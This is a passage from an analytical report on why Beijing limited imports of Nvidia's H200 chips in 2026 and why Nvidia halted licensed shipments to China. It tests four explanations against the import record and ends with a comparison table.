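Judging Beijing's priorities depends on who owned the stockpiled chips as well as how many there were. If Chinese companies had paid for them, Beijing was keeping those companies from using their own equipment, which would be strong evidence that compute was not its first priority. If the chips still belonged to Nvidia, Beijing had refused or delayed a purchase, as it had been doing since January. In either case, the sales figure suggests that Chinese companies bought less than a quarter of the chips approved in January.

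### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress told analysts on 17 November, five days after Huang resigned as chief executive, that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's statement that shipments had already ended was firmer than its earlier forecasts, because it meant that sales would stop. In August, Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data centre computing products in China for the coming quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion of them.

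Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) linked the halt in shipments to tighter American export controls, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that Washington had issued new rules the day before. But the rule on remote computing dealt mainly with data centres outside China, so it does not by itself explain why Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to Chinese buyers.

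Nvidia may have decided on its own to stop the sales. On the day of Kress's statement, it also announced a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang had lobbied hard for the sales, and licensed Hopper products brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue that quarter. New leaders facing hostile questions in Congress could reasonably have decided that the sales were not worth the trouble.

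Beijing gave Nvidia a simpler commercial reason to halt, since there was little point in sending more H200s if hundreds of thousands were already stuck in Hong Kong. Any of these causes could have been enough, and no public evidence shows which was decisive. The halt therefore can't count as another Chinese refusal or as proof that Washington ended the trade.

Some Chinese experts already expected American supply to become less reliable. Ng (2026) interviewed Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar who advises China's foreign ministry, for *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* after Huang's resignation but before the halt became public. Wu said some people in China wanted to keep buying American chips for their performance, while others wanted to concentrate on domestic ones. He said tighter American controls would help the second group because they showed that "the US cannot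 be relied upon".

Wu's account fits the stop-and-start record of 2026 well. It would also explain why the government could plan a quota in July and still be holding back large imports in November. But he did not name the agencies or officials on either side, and he was describing opinion in November, when events had given the sceptics new arguments.

### The explanations against the record

Of the explanations, a shortage of compute fits the number of chips that arrived least well. If the shortage had been Beijing's main concern, imports should have risen quickly after Washington licensed the buyers in May. The companies still needed the chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reported that a Reuters review had found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around Nvidia's restricted processors. But the central government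 can put other aims first even when a project's backers badly want Nvidia chips. The shortage does explain why Beijing relaxed its limits in July, a decision for which The Information's sources cited demand as a reason.

If officials were holding the H200 back as leverage, they would probably have released more of it around a summit or after an American concession. They released none around the May summit, and they relaxed the limits in July, when no summit was near.

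It is hard to see Washington's restraint in blacklisting Chinese companies as a concession made in exchange for the July decision, so it seems to offer little support for the bargaining explanation. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the department had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since October. But this restraint began before the January block and continued both while Beijing was refusing the chip and while it was letting some in.

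The small quotas are consistent with both protecting Chinese chipmakers and distrusting American supply, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Beijing's delay in admitting the Hong Kong stockpile somewhat favours protection, because Washington could no longer stop those chips from being delivered. Nvidia's halt could make the difference clearer. With no further shipments expected, admitting the stockpile would do little to make Chinese companies rely on future American deliveries, but it would still displace Chinese chips. If Beijing now lets the chips in, distrust of American supply was probably the stronger reason for the delay, whereas keeping them out would point to protection.

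| Explanation | What it predicted for February to November | What happened | How far the result tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Small quotas, with work reserved for Chinese chips | Possibly under 200,000 chips allowed; Chinese chips preferred for inference; most H200s kept off the mainland | Fits best, though fear of an American cut-off predicted similar quotas |
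| Distrust of American chips and supply | A cap on purchases, and no H200s in sensitive systems | A cap, with the known deliveries going to internet companies | Fits the cap; explains less well why chips already in Hong Kong stayed there |
| Bargaining with Washington | Imports rising around summits or after American concessions | Limits eased in July, with no known concession in return | Counts against it, though private terms remain possible |
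| Shortage of computing power | Large imports soon after Washington licensed the buyers | About 10,000 chips each for several companies, after months of delay | Explains the easing in July, but not the small numbers |
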